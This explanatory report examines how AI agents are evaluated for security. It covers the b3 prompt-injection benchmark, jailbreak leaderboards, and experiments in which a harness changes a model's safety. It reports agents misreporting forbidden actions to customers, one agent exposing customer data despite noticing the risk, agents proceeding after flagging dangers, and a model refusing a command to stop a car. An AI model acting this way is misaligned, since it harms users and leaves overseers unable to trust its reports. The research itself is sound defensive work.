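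For the invoice agent, an evaluator would freeze C₂ just after the harness has added the invoice text, insert a line about a new bank account, and score the reply 1 if it contains a request to pay that account. A subtler attack might take effect only at the fourth reply, when the model normally requests payment. An evaluator using a snapshot of C₂ would miss this attack but could detect it with a snapshot of C₄, because the invoice is still in the record.

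The benchmark has ten invented applications, four of which the user attacks directly.

| Application | Where the attack is | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling coach | User's message | Its confidential instructions |
| Travel planner | Web page | A phishing link in the itinerary |
| Desktop assistant | Description of a tool | The user's chat history |
| Mental health chatbot | User's message | Foul language |
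| Chatbot with memory | Stored memory | Talk only of Winnie-the-Pooh |
| Investment adviser | Uploaded PDF | A favourable recommendation |
| Code reviewer | Rules file | Malicious code in a proposed fix |
| Shopping agent | User's message | Details of its tools |
| Company messenger | User's message | An email to all staff in the chief executive's name |
| Legal assistant | Court filing | Witness information sent to an outsider |

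Each application has three levels of defence, which makes 30 snapshots. Level 1 has minimal security instructions. Level 2 has more elaborate instructions and, where relevant, more harmless material around the attack. Level 3 uses the level 1 instructions but adds a second call in which the same model judges whether something is wrong. McDermid and colleagues warn that AI guarding AI is prone to common-mode failure, in which two parts fail in the same way at the same time, unless the guard is a different model with different training data.

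To collect attacks, the researchers turned the applications into an online game and recruited 947 players. The game assigned each player one of seven models and returned a score after every attempt, so players could adjust their wording and try again. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75 out of 100. The researchers replayed the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the seven strongest for each application and level, 210 in total.

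They then ran the 210 attacks on 34 models, some of them both with and without reasoning, the working-out that a model writes before it answers. Every application has 21 attacks, which each model faced at all three levels, five times each. That makes 3,150 scored outputs per model. The vulnerability score V is an average of averages:

V(*m*) = the mean over 30 snapshots of (the mean over 21 attacks of (the mean over 5 repeats of the score)).

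A lower V is better. The researchers resampled the scores to compute a 95% confidence interval for each V. V can also cover a subset of the snapshots.

V gives partial credit, so it is not an attack success rate. In the company messenger, the score averages the sender, the recipients and the text of the forged email, so an attack that gets two of these exactly right and the third entirely wrong scores 0.67. A V of 0.3 could mean that 30% of attacks succeeded completely or that every attack scored 0.3. The attacks are the strongest 0.1% of those collected, so V does not predict how many real invoices would fool the model.

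Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on. Among other models tested with reasoning, Grok 4 scored 0.20, GPT-5 0.28, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.36 and Qwen3 32B 0.59. All 34 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the patterns are more useful now than the ranking.

Reasoning made most models more secure, although two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano, became less so. The researchers note that an earlier contest had led to a different conclusion about reasoning. In the six model families they compared, larger models were not significantly more secure than smaller ones without reasoning, and were only modestly more secure with it. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only eighth and fourteenth for security. A product developer therefore can't assume that the largest or most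 capable model is the most secure.

Closed models generally did better than models anyone can download. But Bazinska and colleagues caution that closed models usually come with extra filters, while they tested the downloadable ones without any. A test of a closed model is therefore a test of the developer's whole service, including any filters.

It is less clear how much the ranking depends on the choice of attacks and applications. When the researchers replaced the ten applications with ten new ones and had a model adapt the attacks, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. When they adapted those attacks back to the original applications, the correlation was only 0.57. They take this as evidence that the quality of the attacks matters more than the choice of applications. They also report that about 97% of random rankings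 would score below 0.75 and about 90% below 0.57. Those percentages fit a comparison of seven models, not 34, so the check seems to cover only a small part of the full ranking.

Attack quality is also a problem for anyone reusing b3, because the researchers withheld the best attacks to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training against them. The public attacks score 0.18 on average, compared with 0.56 for the 210 withheld ones, so a company that runs the public version may get a different ranking.

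The maker of the invoice agent would also need to look at more than the overall score. Four of the ten applications test attacks by the user, and the wholesaler's bookkeeper has no reason to attack the agent. Hidden text causes the model to use a tool in only two applications, the desktop assistant and the legal assistant, and this is how a planted instruction would trigger a payment. The best and worst models differed between types of attack, and Bazinska and colleagues advise choosing a model for a specific use.

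### From one call to a whole agent

The chance that a planted instruction leads to a wrongful payment is r × q × h, where r is the chance that the instruction reaches the model, q is the chance that the model then asks for the payment, and h is the chance that the harness and the bank carry it out. Tests of a model snapshot alone provide evidence only about q.

Suppose q is 0.4, a filter removes nine out of ten planted instructions, and the payment tool blocks 19 out of 20 payments to unknown accounts. Then r is 0.1, h is 0.05, and the chance of a wrongful payment is 0.002, or one in 500. In a product with the same model but no filter or block, the chance is 0.4, which is 200 times as high, even though the model's test result is the same.

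Bazinska and colleagues justify testing single calls by arguing that a model that is weak in one step will be weak over many. This may be true of the model, but it doesn't follow for the agent, because tool permissions can make h very small. The researchers acknowledge that such restrictions are crucial in real agents but deliberately left them out to compare models.

Comparing models can be useful even when the number for a single model is not. Replacing a model whose q is 0.4 with one whose q is 0.2 halves the risk, whatever the values of r and h, as long as they stay the same. A product developer choosing between models could therefore learn something from a snapshot that resembles its own product. Experiments that compare a bare model with an agent are needed to test whether such rankings hold in practice.

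A good score can also mislead when an attacker can keep trying. If q is only 0.02, a dishonest supplier who sends 50 planted invoices has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent and nothing else blocks them.

Some attacks need several steps to succeed. Bazinska and colleagues give the example of a research agent that reads the web and writes a report, and a trading agent that reads the report and buys shares. They suggest scoring each step with its own snapshot and using the lower score as a lower bound on the risk to the whole system.

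This isn't right if the scores are chances of success. Suppose half the attacks get from the web into the report, and 40% of those then cause a purchase. The chance that an attack does both is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but the lower of the two scores is 0.4. Since an attack can't pass both steps more often than it passes either one, the lower score is a maximum for that route. The researchers call it a lower bound because an attacker might have other routes. Those could raise the total risk, but they don't make 0.4 a minimum. The product, 0.2, would be a minimum if the snapshot for the second step used reports like those the research agent writes.

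The benchmark also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model under test. The players adjusted their attacks to seven older models, and b3 replays the results unchanged on all 34. In the 2026 contest, attacks that beat the most robust models also worked in 44–81% of attempts against others, but attacks that beat vulnerable models rarely worked on robust ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not among the seven models in the game, so part of its lead may exist because players never attacked it. But the seven scored about the same on average as the models that players never attacked, which suggests the effect is not large overall.

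b3 also does not check whether a model still does its job, which Feng and colleagues did check with their harmless versions. *INFUSE* (2026), which tests whole agents on 19 models, reports a misleadingly low attack success rate of 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit had cut the model's runs short.

Most tests leave out attacks that unfold over several sessions or lie dormant. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) examined ten benchmarks for agent security and found none that covers them. A snapshot can start with a poisoned memory, as b3's chatbot does, but it can't show how easily an attacker would get the text into the memory.

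### Comparing developers' safeguards

The b3 benchmark tests whether an attacker can turn an agent against its purpose. Model developers also build safeguards against users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge or compare these safeguards. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, published an outside comparison of them in July 2026.

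*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models against the same 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The tests used 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers called an attack a universal jailbreak if it got past a model's safeguards on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

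| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The gap is too wide for details of the method to explain. F5 Labs, part of a security vendor, also gave the new Grok the lowest security score on its list in August 2026. The new Grok scored 45.20, down from 70.28 for Grok 4.3, so a newer version of a model can be less secure than the one it replaces.

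The exact counts are less reliable. An AI model graded the responses, and when people checked 600 of them, they found that it had marked 2.3% of the harmless responses as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. The true counts are therefore probably higher, and the two counts of zero may leave out attacks that scored just below the threshold.

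FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the $58 attack on Grok worked in every area tested. The technical report supports a weaker claim. Its cost figure is for an attack that is universal in at least one area, and even among the expert's attacks, none was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, although such attacks are often more powerful. They treat their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails lacks defences that other developers already use, but one that passes is not necessarily secure. So a buyer can be more confident in rejecting a model based on the leaderboard than in approving one.

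How much each kind of test matters to a product developer depends on the product. A company that sells a general assistant to the public has to worry about users who want help with a weapon, while the maker of the invoice agent has to worry about suppliers who hide instructions in their invoices. Good results on one kind of test don't guarantee good results on the other. On b3, Grok 4 did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet its successor, Grok 4.5, had the weakest safeguards of the four models FAR.AI tested. Because the versions differ as well as the tests, this doesn't prove that the two kinds of security are unrelated. But a software company that picked its model from FAR.AI's table would still not know how often that model follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

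## Do safety results for a model hold once it is built into an agent?

Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a model follows 2% of the instructions that attackers plant in documents. The maker of the invoice agent would like to assume about the same rate inside its own harness. If that were true, q in the formula r × q × h would depend only on the model, and one test could serve every product that uses it.

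In 2026 several researchers tested whether a model's safety results hold in an agent by keeping the model the same and changing the software around it, called the harness. Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, two of three harnesses changed the average safety score by less than a point. In another, a model that complied with 2% of harmful requests under attack complied with up to 60% inside a research agent.

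### Small changes on average

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models the same safety questions without a harness and in three simple harnesses, and scored 60,112 responses. The questions tested for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's opinions to please them. They also tested whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar.

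One harness was a tool loop that let the model work in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. Another added a critic, a second call to the same model that checked the first answer and allowed one revision. The last, a question splitter, broke each question into parts, sent each part to the model separately and made a final call to combine the answers.

The models gave safe responses 75.9% of the time with no harness, 75.1% in the tool loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with the question splitter. Gringras had decided before collecting the data to treat a difference of less than two points as negligible. The tool loop and the critic stayed within that limit, but the splitter lowered the rate by 7.3 points.

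Individual models changed far more than these averages suggest. On the sycophancy questions, the splitter raised the average score by only 0.4 points. But the share of cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% on its own to 32.2% in the splitter. Llama 4's share rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. A product developer using Opus could not have learned about its decline from the average.

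The critic's small average effect also combined gains and losses. It made the models more truthful on the questions about misconceptions, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. Across 46,354 paired comparisons, adding a harness changed the verdict on a response 14.8% of the time, in either direction.

Task completion can also differ between harnesses on many individual cases even when the average success rates are similar. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared two harnesses for a Qwen model on 570 cases. The model succeeded on 75 cases only in one harness and on 59 only in the other. Its overall success rates therefore differed by less than three percentage points, although the outcome changed with the harness in almost a quarter of the cases.

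### How the question is asked

The form of a question can affect safety results more than the harness does. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in two versions, multiple-choice and open-ended.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

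The models looked safer on all three safety tests when they wrote their own answers than when they answered multiple-choice questions. They did worse on open-ended questions in general knowledge, so the open-ended format wasn't simply easier. But a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI model marked the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the marking.

The format also changed which model scored best. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion most often, 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.6. In the open-ended version, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 75.0% to 60.0%. Agents seldom receive a list of answers to choose from. The invoice agent has to decide whether to pay, ask or stop, so a multiple-choice score may misrepresent its model even without a harness.

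Part of the 7.3-point fall under the question splitter also came from a change in format. When the splitter broke a question into parts, it usually left the list of answers out of every call but the last. Gringras reran 200 of the questions on five models with the list restored in every call. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered none of its 7.5 points. Restoring the list also meant changing the instructions, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the loss was due to format.

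The marking method can reverse a finding. Gringras compared an AI judge with a simpler program that looked for typical refusal words, and found that the program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In one case, a 14.2-point fall for DeepSeek under the simpler program became a 3.6-point rise when the AI judge marked the same responses.

### Harmful requests to research agents

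In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) found much larger effects when they tested research agents for chemistry and biology. They put four GPT models in five research-agent harnesses and made 50 harmful chemistry requests to each agent and to each bare model. They made the requests directly, then with two simple attacks, and finally with an attack that adapts to the model's replies. AI judges examined three responses to each request, and the attacker succeeded if any of them was harmful.

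The table gives the success rate for the bare model, followed by the range across the five harnesses. The last column shows the result for whichever of the four approaches worked best in each case.

| Model | Direct requests | Adaptive attack | Most successful approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% → 2–72% | 56% → 36–76% | 56% → 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% → 4–50% | 2% → 38–60% | 26% → 52–60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% → 8–28% | 10% → 28–66% | 36% → 36–66% |
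| GPT-6 Luna | 4% → 2–4% | 2% → 8–30% | 16% → 18–30% |

Even without an attack, GPT-5.2 complied with 72% of the direct requests in a harness called DrugAgent, compared with 2% on its own and 2% in another harness, STELLA. The newest model, GPT-6 Luna, resisted direct requests in every harness, including DrugAgent, so compliance depended on the combination of model and harness.

The adaptive attack succeeded on 1 of 50 requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 30 of 50 in each of two harnesses. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson method) are 0.4% to 10.5% for the bare model and 46% to 72% for the agents. The intervals are far apart, so the small number of requests can't explain the difference. But the intervals account only for chance in which requests were chosen. Lee and colleagues ran each adaptive attack once because of its cost, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. They also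 had no chemist check whether the harmful answers were correct.

The 2% figure makes the bare GPT-5.5 look safer than it is. One of the simple attacks succeeded against it on 26% of requests, and a real attacker would use whatever worked. The harnesses roughly doubled that rate, to between 52% and 60%, which is a serious increase but far smaller than 2% to 60%. By this measure, 18 of the 20 combinations of model and harness were worse than the bare model, one was the same, and one was better: GPT-5.2 in CACTUS, where the rate fell from 56% to 36%.

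It isn't clear which part of a harness weakens a model's refusals. Lee and colleagues switched off parts of two harnesses. With GPT-5.5, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54% of requests in the full STELLA harness, 52% without its external tools and 56% without its memory. The tools and memory therefore account for little of the increase in attack success. The instructions, the repeated calls and the way the harness organises the work remain possible causes.

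A harness's effect on a model's ability also does not predict its effect on safety. STELLA raised GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62% to 76% without making it more compliant with direct requests. ChemToolAgent raised the score to 68% but also raised compliance from 2% to 20%. DrugAgent cut the science score to 28% and had the highest compliance of all. Better performance under a new harness therefore does not show a product developer whether the model still refuses what it should.

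### Coding and office agents

Tests that place traps in an agent's working material are closer to the invoice agent's situation. Feng and colleagues tested 11 models, each in four or five harnesses, on 212 coding tasks that each contain a trap. The figures below are the shares of tasks on which the agent caused verified harm, counting only tasks whose harmless version it could complete.

| Model | Safest harness | Least safe harness | Difference |
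|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.4% (OpenCode) | 97.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 8.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.5% (OpenCode) | 63.6% (Codex) | 7.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 28.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 7.8 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% (Pi) | 33.3% (Claude Code) | 14.6 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) | 48.6 points |

For 10 of the 11 models, the safest and least safe harnesses differed by 6 to 15 points. The exception was GLM-5.3, which was the second-safest of the 11 models in Mini-SWE-agent but the third least safe of nine in Codex. It completed 96.2% of the harmless tasks in both harnesses, so doing less work doesn't explain why it was safer in Mini-SWE-agent.

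These overall rates don't clearly support the researchers' finding that the harness matters more for stronger models. The rates for the two weakest models varied by 8 and 11 points between harnesses, as much as those for most of the others. The finding comes from comparing the harnesses task by task. Stronger models more often caused harm on a task in one harness but not in another than weaker models did.

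Feng and colleagues describe one way a harness can make a model less careful. Codex includes an instruction to keep working until the request is completely resolved, while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi do not. In one Codex run, Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning that a change would expose customers' data to anyone with a link. It mentioned pausing as an option, then cited the harness's instructions to work without approval and went ahead. In another run under the same instructions, the model stopped.

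That mechanism doesn't explain GLM-5.3's result, because Kimi K3 received the same instructions and its overall rate was only four points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent. The harnesses also sent different settings for reasoning and output randomness, which Feng and colleagues didn't test separately. GLM's developer could have tested the model in four of the five harnesses without seeing a rate above 46%.

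*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions in 128 tasks where the user's own request is harmless, including some that involve payments and refunds. Four models ran each task three times in each of three harnesses, and an AI judge decided whether the attack had succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
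| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot but third safest in OpenClaw, where attackers succeeded against it more than four times as often. It completed at least 92% of its legitimate tasks in all three harnesses. Nanobot was the safest harness for three of the models, and Hermes was the safest for MiniMax M3. Kimi K2.6 had the highest attack success rate in every harness, although the difference between it and DeepSeek in Hermes was too small to be meaningful.

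A model can also identify a danger and go ahead anyway, without the harness stopping it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific security risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attack still succeeded in 54.7%. An evaluator who only asked a model whether an invoice looked suspicious could therefore get a reassuring result even if the agent would go on to pay it.

An agent may seem safer only because it has stopped working. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested office agents with a series of requests that starts with harmless edits and leads up to an unsafe one, such as removing a requirement for human approval. They then moved four of their nine models from their own minimal harness into widely used ones.

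Three of the four models hardly changed from one harness to another. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made the unsafe change in more than 90% of cases in every harness. GLM 5.1 stayed between 20.6% and 23.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 20.5% to 24.4% in Claude Code, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 156 cases. GPT-5.3 Codex's rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8% in the Codex harness, but it also almost stopped making harmless edits. Bisconti and colleagues' combined score for usefulness and restraint fell from 68.5% to 0.6% for that model.

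### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things. The clearest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who used the same models, harnesses and requests throughout. With direct requests, the median change across their 20 combinations of model and harness was an increase of one point, and the largest change was 70 points. Depending on which figure they used, someone could summarize the same data as showing that harnesses make almost no difference or that a harness can destroy a model's safety.

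The result depends as much on the type of test as on the type of summary. Under the adaptive attack, the median change for those 20 combinations was an increase of 27 points. The low scores of some bare models, including GPT-5.5, exaggerate that increase, but the pattern makes sense because a harness gives an attacker more text to influence and more steps at which to try. An ordinary question uses few of these opportunities.

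Harness effects tend to be smaller in ordinary work, though they aren't negligible for every model. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in five harnesses in a simulated bank, with 156 customer cases and rules based on EU law. The customers were sometimes impatient but never tried to trick the agent. Averaged over the models, the agents handled 87.3% of cases correctly in the worst harness and 92.1% in the best.

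For one Qwen model, however, the range was 82.1% to 93.6%. It did best when a second call to the same model reviewed each action, and worst when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its instructions. This moved it from first to last among the four models. Another model varied by only 1.9 percentage points. Huyut treats the difference between models as suggestive, because a statistical test gave a 7% probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance.

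The choice of harness explains another part of the disagreement. Gringras calculates that the harness accounts for 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, and the choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1%. But two of the three harnesses in that experiment did little to the model. In the tool loop, the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the recorded runs, and it couldn't change anything outside the conversation. The 0.5% also leaves out effects that differ from model to model, so Opus's loss and Llama's gain largely cancel out. Gringras warns that the small effects may not extend to commercial agents with richer tools.

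Results can also differ because of how they are scored. Gringras scored one response per question in each condition, while Feng and colleagues counted a task as harmful if the agent did harm in any of four runs. Across all their combinations, the harm rate was 46.0% for a single run and 55.0% for any of four. For GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, the rate under direct requests was 50% for an average run and 72% for any of three. A buyer who compared one developer's single-run figure with another's any-of-four figure could wrongly attribute a difference caused by the scoring rule to the harness.

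An agent tends to respond to the same trap in the same way each time, so the rise from 46% to 55% is small. If each run had an independent 46% chance of causing harm, at least one of four runs would do so 91% of the time. A dishonest supplier who sends the same invoice 50 times would therefore gain less than if each attempt were independent, though one who changes the wording each time might gain more.

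Finally, results may depend on whether researchers read what an agent wrote or check what it did. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's simulated bank, the agent told the customer that it had not taken the forbidden action. A reviewer who saw only the conversation would have recorded these as correct refusals. Two AI judges and a human check supported the finding, which Huyut labels exploratory. Similarly, the invoice agent could tell the bookkeeper that it had held a payment that the bank had already made.

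### How far to rely on a model's score

A product developer can use model-level scores to compare models if the differences are large. Mini-SWE-agent is a simple, generic harness, so results in it are close to a model-level evaluation. Feng and colleagues ran all 11 of their models in Mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The three rankings correlate with one another at 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between Mini-SWE-agent and Codex is lower, at 0.75 for the nine models that ran in both, mainly because of GLM-5.3.

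The correlations are this high partly because the models differ so much. Qwen3.5-4B caused harm on about nine tasks in ten in every harness, so any reasonable test would rank it last. The order of the best models changed with the harness. Qwen3.8-Max came first in Mini-SWE-agent and Pi, but Claude Opus 4.8 came first in OpenCode and Claude Code. A company that sees harm rates of 25% and 90% in a generic harness can therefore drop the worse model, but if the rates are 25% and 30%, it needs to test both models in its own product.

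Predicting how often a finished agent will cause harm is much harder. A company can't adjust a model's score by a fixed amount to account for the harness, because the change ranged from 20 points better to 70 points worse in Lee and colleagues' experiment alone. Single-call tests such as b3 have the same limitation, since each snapshot fixes the text that a harness would otherwise determine.

The savings from shared testing depend on c, the fraction of a model test that each product developer can reuse. The experiments suggest that c is high for ruling out weak models and low for estimating a particular agent's failure rate. A shared test could save 40 companies from each having to examine a long list of models, but each company would still need to test the few it might use.

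Some weaknesses carry over reliably, especially when the model lacks an ability that the harness doesn't supply. In Huyut's bank, agents had to count the days since a customer signed a credit agreement. They got 67% of these cases right, both in the basic tool loop and when a second call to the same model checked the work. The reviewer probably made the same mistakes as the agent. An evaluator who found that a model miscounts days could warn every company that uses it for invoices with payment deadlines, and each company could use ordinary code to count them.

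The harm rates in these experiments don't predict how often a well-restricted product would cause harm. Feng and colleagues turned off the permission checks in Claude Code and Codex so that the agents could work without interruption. In Huyut's bank, every transaction an agent requested went through unless the harness with the reviewer stopped it first. These choices show what the model decides to do, but they largely remove the protection that h represents in the formula, such as a payment tool that refuses unknown accounts.

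The experiments show that q can change with the harness, so the software company has to measure it in its own product. Lee and colleagues recommend also running the same tests on the bare model, and repeating them whenever the model, instructions, tools or way the work is organised changes. Comparing the results would help the company find out who should fix a failure. If the bare model and the finished agent both follow an instruction hidden in an invoice, the model's developer needs to know. If only the agent does, the company should start by checking its own harness.

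## What must a model evaluation state for a product developer to rely on it?

A good score for a model can't replace a test of the invoice agent, because the harness can change how often the model follows a planted instruction. But the software company can't investigate everything about the model, so it needs a report it can use. Companies in other industries also build products from parts they didn't make, and some have worked out what the maker should document and what the buyer has to check.

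### Why safe parts can make an unsafe product

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for effects that build up as components feed into one another. Its example is a mental-health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies all this as a mental health crisis. The company's server then sends a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The company now has a formal report on file, although the employee was only briefly stressed.

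Each component may have worked as intended. The messages were relevant, the classifier's answer was reasonable for the text it received, and the model followed the plan. Testing the language model alone would not reveal the problem, because the misunderstanding arose before the model received any input.

Neumann and Singh call AI supply chains non-modular and compare them to soup. A cook can take the tomato out of a salad, but the ingredients of a soup have blended, and a bad taste may come from their combination. Components can also dampen or cancel one another's effects, so a product may be safer than its parts.

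A property that looks safe in a model can be dangerous in a product. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns a driver's spoken commands into instructions for the car. One model refused when told to stop. Developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful, but refusing to stop a car is dangerous. Some models also took many seconds to respond, which is too slow for steering however good the answer is.

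The components often belong to different companies, and each company usually sees only its own. Suppose the model developer tests its model in a harness that labels every attachment as coming from an outsider. The software company's harness adds the invoice text without a label, because its engineers don't know the label matters. The developer's score is accurate and the software company's code works as designed, but the agent is easier to fool than the model was in the developer's test.

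Testing the finished agent could expose this weakness, but Neumann and Singh point out that tests of whole applications often reveal a failure without showing which combination of components caused it. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often cascades do harm, so the harness experiments are better evidence that the effects can be large.

### Results with conditions attached

A model report can still be useful if it gives each result together with the conditions under which it holds. The product developer then shows that its product meets those conditions and tests whatever the report leaves out. For the invoice agent, an invented result might read:

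> Version 3.1 of the model, with the developer's filters on, requested a payment to the attacker's account in 3 of 300 attempts. Each attempt hid one English instruction in a PDF invoice, which the test harness labelled as outside material. The attackers did not adapt their instructions to this model.

The software company can compare each sentence with its own product. If its customers receive scanned invoices in Polish, the result doesn't cover those invoices. If its harness adds no label, the company can add one or repeat the test without the label.

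Published assessments may not make clear what they cover. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use) about whether its models could scheme. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the safety case did not specify whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its harness, memory, tools and guardrails. It covered "internal deployment" but did not give full details of which teams would use the model or for what purposes.

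*Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends disclosing whether the tested version differs from the released one and whether evaluators left out any results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, also recommends stating the threat model, a description of the danger the test addresses. For the invoice agent, the threat is a supplier who can write anything on an invoice but can't change the harness.

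In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine a fictional robot maker that wants a coding agent to write its product code. They conclude that a safety case for the model as a component would benefit customers, who could use it in their own safety arguments. Leading model developers do not currently make such documents available.

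Like Narayanan and Kapoor, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) questions whether anyone can assess a model's safety apart from the system around it. That doubt counts against a general safety certificate, but a result stated with its test conditions claims only to describe what happened in one setting.

The harder problem is that the software company can't guarantee every condition. It can control the settings, labels and tools, but not what strangers write on invoices. The assumption that real attacks resemble those in the test may stop being true within a month if somebody publishes a new technique.

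### Parts designed before the car

The "safety element out of context" in the car standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, shows how a supplier can put its assumptions in writing. Part 10 of the standard gives guidance on the method but sets no requirements. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, explains how car makers use such an element.

A microcontroller supplier doesn't know which car its chip will go into, so it assumes a set of safety requirements and develops the chip to meet them. It also lists "assumptions of use", conditions that the car maker has to fulfil. The supplier puts the assumed requirements and the assumptions of use in a safety manual, and prepares a safety case showing that the chip meets the assumed requirements.

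The car maker compares the assumed requirements with those of its actual car and checks every assumption of use. If something doesn't match, the car maker has to add safety measures or choose another part. It must also address any safety requirement that the part doesn't cover. For example, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a safety manual from the chip maker Microchip, makes the company that builds the chip into a system responsible for verifying and fulfilling all the assumptions.

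A manual for a model could work the same way. It might state that the developer's results apply when the harness labels outside text, the model handles one invoice at a time and ordinary code checks every payment. If the software company wanted the agent to process 50 invoices together, it would know that the results didn't cover that use.

The method is harder to apply to a model, as McDermid and colleagues' trouble with an electric motor suggests. ZVEI does not assign ordinary software a probability of failure, because a fault either violates a safety requirement or doesn't. A model, however, may follow one planted instruction and ignore another with the same meaning, so its manual could give only a failure rate for the attacks tested.

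A general-purpose chip often has functions that a particular car doesn't need, and ISO 26262 accepts this if engineers can ensure that those functions stay off. The model in the invoice agent also has abilities the agent doesn't need, such as writing software and imitating the wholesaler's chief executive. The software company can withhold tools that would make these abilities dangerous, but it can't turn off the abilities themselves.

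Car makers are also used to following a machine-learning component from data collection to testing. They can't do that with a general-purpose model whose training they don't control, as Feakins and colleagues point out. A safety manual would tell them how to use the model, but they would still have to trust the model developer's account of how it made the model.

### Audit reports that leave out a supplier

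When a company outsources its payroll, its auditor needs to know whether the payroll firm's controls work. The payroll firm can hire an auditor to write one report for all its customers. US accountants call this a SOC (System and Organization Controls) report. The international standard ISAE 3402 covers services that affect customers' financial reporting, which could include an invoice agent. The details below come from its Malaysian edition, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022).

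A type 1 report covers the description and design of the controls on a particular date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period and lists the tests and results. A wholesaler choosing an invoice agent would learn more from a type 2 report, because a well-designed approval rule is of little use if the software often skips it.

The audit report can treat the software company's own supplier, the model developer, in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the model developer's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the report describes the model developer's services but excludes its controls, and the auditor must state that they are excluded. According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a carve-out report must also list the types of controls that the company expects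 its supplier to have. The auditor still examines how the software company monitors the model developer, which may include reading the developer's audit report.

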